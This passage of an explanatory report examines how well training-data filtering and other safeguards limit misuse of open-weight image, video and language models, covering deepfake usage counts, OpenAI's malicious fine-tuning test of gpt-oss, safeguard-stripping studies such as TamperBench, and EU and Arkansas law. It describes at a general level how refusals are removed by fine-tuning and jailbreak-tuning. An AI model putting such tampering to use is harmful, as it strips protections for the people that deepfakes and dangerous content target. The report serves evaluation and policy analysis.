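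The 1.x versions also had a head start. DreamBooth, a technique published in September 2022, let users teach a model a particular person's face from three to five pictures, and hobbyists soon built simple interfaces and add-ons for the existing models. An add-on made for one version often doesn't work with the next. By 2023, someone who wanted sexual pictures could choose from a large collection for 1.x but would find almost nothing for 2.x, so a small initial difference could have grown by itself.

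SDXL is the best answer to this objection. It also started without add-ons but ended up with the highest ratio of the three, so sexual use did not simply stay with the oldest model. But the comparison only helps if SDXL's training data contained sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues think Stability AI returned to such data after complaints about 2.0. Since the company didn't disclose this, their main evidence is the rise in sexual use, which the training data are supposed to explain.

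However, Stability AI claims "robust filters on training data to remove unsafe images" for versions it developed by itself, according to its undated web page *Stable Safety*. If this covers SDXL and "unsafe" includes ordinary nudity, the filter either missed a great deal or affected use much less than the comparison suggests. The company may mean only illegal images, in which case there is no contradiction.

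Filtering still seems the most likely reason for much of the difference in the ratio. Controlled experiments show that models learn less about a subject when developers filter it out, and users of 2.0 complained about losing exactly the content the filter was meant to remove. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

### What users did instead

The 186 sexual variants of 2.x show that people could teach the filtered model what it lacked, as Creţu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments would suggest. Few people did, presumably because 1.x was free and already did what they wanted. The count therefore shows the filter's effect only when an unfiltered alternative is available. If 1.x had never existed, many more people might have fine-tuned 2.x.

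The filter also had no effect on the copies of 1.x that people had already downloaded. Reports involving generative AI to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases, rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. These figures also cover material other than images, such as grooming guides, and better reporting may explain part of the rise. But they are not evidence that releasing one filtered version reduced abuse overall. The release may mainly have affected which model people used for abuse.

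Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards are still useful once an unsafe model is public. They draw a comparison with online piracy, where one analysis found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. Determined people could still find the material, but casual users bought it instead. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, so small obstacles could stop a good number of them.

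The comparison with piracy has a weakness, because a person who can't find a pirated film can buy a legal copy, while a person who can't get a sexual picture of a classmate from 2.x can get it from 1.x. The comparison therefore supports making every easy source harder to reach more than it supports filtering a single model. Even that is difficult. When Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a larger model-sharing site, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests.

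OpenAI's DALL-E 2, released in April 2022, had a better record. Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used it at scale to make sexual images of specific people. OpenAI had filtered the training data, but it also kept the weights private, checked prompts and images, and suspended suspicious accounts, so we can't tell from this record how much the filter contributed.

### Open video models

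Video generators have now reached the stage that image generators reached in 2022. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse imagery, reported finding 26,362% more photorealistic AI abuse videos in 2025 than in 2024. The increase shows that the tools now work, although a percentage that large implies a very small number in 2024.

To find out which models people use for sexual videos, Kamachee and colleagues took every general-purpose open video generator from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads on Hugging Face in the month before 8 October 2025. This gave them ten model families. They examined more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but could get counts only from six Reddit forums (three for sexual content and three for other content), Civitai and an archive of Civitai's models.

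They searched for each model by name and calculated its share of the sexual results and its share of the other results. On Reddit, for instance, Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 40.1% of the hits in the sexual forums and 15.8% in the others, a ratio of 2.54. A ratio above 1 means that a model is more popular for sexual content than for other content, relative to its competitors. It doesn't mean that most of the model's videos are sexual. These ratios also aren't comparable with the Stable Diffusion ratios, which divide one count of variants by another. The table shows seven of the ten families.

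| Model | Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | no figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |
| CogVideoX | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Cosmos | 0.01 | 0.83 | no figure |
| Mochi 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | no figure |

Kamachee and colleagues say the first four models are disproportionately used for sexual content. The evidence is consistent only for Wan 2.x, since each of the other three has a ratio above 1 on just one measure. LTX-Video has the highest ratio of any model on Civitai but one of the lowest on Reddit.

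Even for Wan 2.x, general popularity as an open video model explains much of its dominance in sexual videos. Wan 2.x accounted for 94.1% of the sexual videos counted on Civitai, but also for 90.6% of the others.

The exact ratios are also somewhat uncertain because the searches matched words. Posts in the ordinary forums about mochi, the rice cake, or the cosmos may have been counted as mentions of the models Mochi and Cosmos, which would lower those models' ratios. In a footnote, Kamachee and colleagues also give much lower Reddit ratios for Wan 2.x (1.39) and Stable Video Diffusion (1.04), both still above 1, and don't explain the difference. They counted all sexual content because searching for non-consensual images would have raised ethical and legal problems, so their figures include videos that harm nobody.

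The footnote compares the open models with Grok Imagine, xAI's closed generator, which deliberately allows some sexual content. Grok Imagine's ratio was only 0.58 in November 2025. A few weeks later, people used Grok's image editor to make sexualised pictures of others without their consent, at a peak rate of 7,751 an hour. A company that keeps a model's weights private can restrict what users do with it, but may choose not to.

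### What the developers disclose

The video figures can't show whether filtering works, because only two of the ten developers claim to have filtered sexual content. Alibaba says in one sentence of its technical report on Wan 2.1 that it scored all its training data for such content and filtered by the score, but it doesn't give the threshold or the amount removed. The developers of CogVideoX told Kamachee and colleagues by email that they had filtered their data too, without describing how.

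Wan is the most popular model for sexual videos, while the other model is used for them relatively little. Wan's filter may have been too lenient. Or the filter may have worked, and users then added back what it had removed. Civitai hosts thousands of add-ons that make video models better at sexual content and other specialised tasks. Testing the original Wan model without add-ons would help show which explanation is right.

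Kamachee and colleagues looked for other safeguards in the ten developers' reports. They found no mention of unlearning, tamper resistance or a gradual release that would have let the developer watch for misuse before publishing the weights. Only the report on Cosmos describes tests for sexual content, though CogVideoX's developers claimed by email to have run some. The licences of five models forbid non-consensual sexual imagery, but a developer can hardly enforce this against someone who runs the model on their own computer.

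None of the ten developers reports testing how much sexual content its model can produce after fine-tuning. This is the most serious omission because fine-tuned variants cause much of the harm.

A developer may have done more than it published. Kamachee and colleagues read only English-language reports, and although they wrote to all ten developers, only CogVideoX's replied. They suspect that companies benefit from staying silent, because critics can scrutinize any safeguards a company describes.

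### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and tested it, a process it calls malicious fine-tuning. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, describes this work. OpenAI wanted to estimate the most harm that outsiders could do with the model, so it didn't count the released version's refusals as protection.

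Both experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web while working on them. For cybersecurity, the model practised on capture-the-flag challenges, where it could write and run code over many steps to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find hidden text.

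OpenAI then compared the fine-tuned models with other open and closed models. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" in both subjects on its own risk scale. Compared with existing open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities, but OpenAI judged that it did not substantially advance the state of the art. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

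The test was much more demanding than asking the finished model dangerous questions. OpenAI knows how to train its own models and has more computing power than almost any attacker, so its failure to make gpt-oss outperform o3 is fairly strong evidence that outsiders couldn't have done so at the time.

OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data, but the fact that gpt-oss scored below o3 after malicious fine-tuning is only weak evidence about the effect of filtering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gpt-oss scored 50 and o3 scored 60. The same model trained on unfiltered data might also have reached 50, in which case the filter made no difference, or it might have reached 70, in which case the filter kept gpt-oss below o3. OpenAI doesn't mention an unfiltered version in its published summary, and without one we can't tell which is true.

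Web browsing makes the filter's effect even harder to see, because the model could look up what it had never learned. A filter could therefore remove a lot of knowledge and barely change the final score. Browsing was still a sensible choice for a worst-case test, because a real attacker would have it too.

OpenAI asked how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. That comparison is reasonable for a single release, but it can miss small gains that add up over many releases. If ten developers in turn each raised the best open-weight score by 2%, none would have advanced it substantially, but together they would have raised it by 22%.

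The worst case measured in August 2025 may also go out of date. The weights stay public, and later attackers can use better training methods and the output of stronger models.

Filtering may also weaken a model's other safeguards. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago warns in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* that a model trained without dangerous material could be "naive" and fail to notice that somebody is using it for harm. This could matter on a monitored service, where recognising suspicious requests is part of the protection, but it matters less for open weights because users can remove the refusals anyway.

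### Altered open models

In May 2026, the Financial Times reported that it had removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes with a free tool. The tool's creator claims that people have used it to make more than 3,500 altered models and that these have been downloaded 13 million times in total.

In August 2026, news reports said that researchers could alter every open-weight model they tested. The study behind these reports appears to be *TamperBench* (2026), which offers a standard set of attacks for comparing open-weight language models. It covers nine ways of tampering, including fine-tuning on harmful examples, fine-tuning in several languages, and harmless fine-tuning that accidentally weakens a model. The 21 models it covers include base models, models that could already follow instructions, and models with built-in defences.

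Jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with prompts used to get around refusals, usually did the most damage. The built-in defences were "largely unsuccessful", which is consistent with the results of Zloczower and colleagues' longer attacks on trained resistance. It was less clear whether teaching a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones makes it harder to tamper with, because the effect went in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen3. A developer therefore can't assume that a result for one model family holds for another.

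The newspaper's test and *TamperBench* mainly concern refusals and similar safeguards, so neither is evidence that capability removal fails. The reports show that an open-weight developer who relies on refusals should expect altered copies within hours of release. The tool's creator says he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

### What the law requires

Developers now have a legal reason to prevent some sexual and intimate content. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and systems that generate realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026. Neither covers knowledge of weapons or hacking.

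A provider may not put a system on the market if its purpose is to generate such material, as with "nudification" apps that undress people in photographs. The ban also applies to general-purpose generators if their design, training or capabilities make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and they lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and the provider must correct misuse that people observe or report.

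The regulation doesn't require capability removal. According to its introductory text, the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. The text lists "data cleaning" as one possible safeguard, along with refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and restrictions on use. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

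A company that runs its own generator could probably comply by using gating alone. The developer of an open-weight model has fewer options because, under the introductory text, safeguards should withstand foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification. A filter that users can disable by editing one line of code is unlikely to meet that standard, so the main remaining options are filtering the training data and unlearning.

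The developer's responsibility depends largely on what counts as a significant modification. Training an add-on for sexual pictures takes data, computing and some skill, while loading an existing one takes a few minutes. If loading an add-on is not significant, the developer of a carefully filtered model could be responsible for add-ons that strangers build. If it is significant, the developer is probably not responsible, even when thousands of add-ons are easy to download. The introductory text says only that corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider released the system, for example as open source. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the bans may give a clearer answer. They are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), which also reports that fines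 can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

A developer that tests whether its model can produce child sexual abuse material risks committing a crime if the model does. The regulation's ban makes an exception where national law provides a defence, and its introductory text includes testing for compliance as one possible case. Developers in countries without such a defence still run that risk.

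In the United States, Arkansas took a similar approach in April 2025 with Act 827, which lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the developer had no "reasonable safeguards" against them. Both laws leave open how much safety is reasonable, but it would be hard to argue that filtering adult images is beyond the state of the art, since Stability AI did it for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022. Proving that a filter works is harder, and a single sentence like the one in Alibaba's report would be weak evidence.
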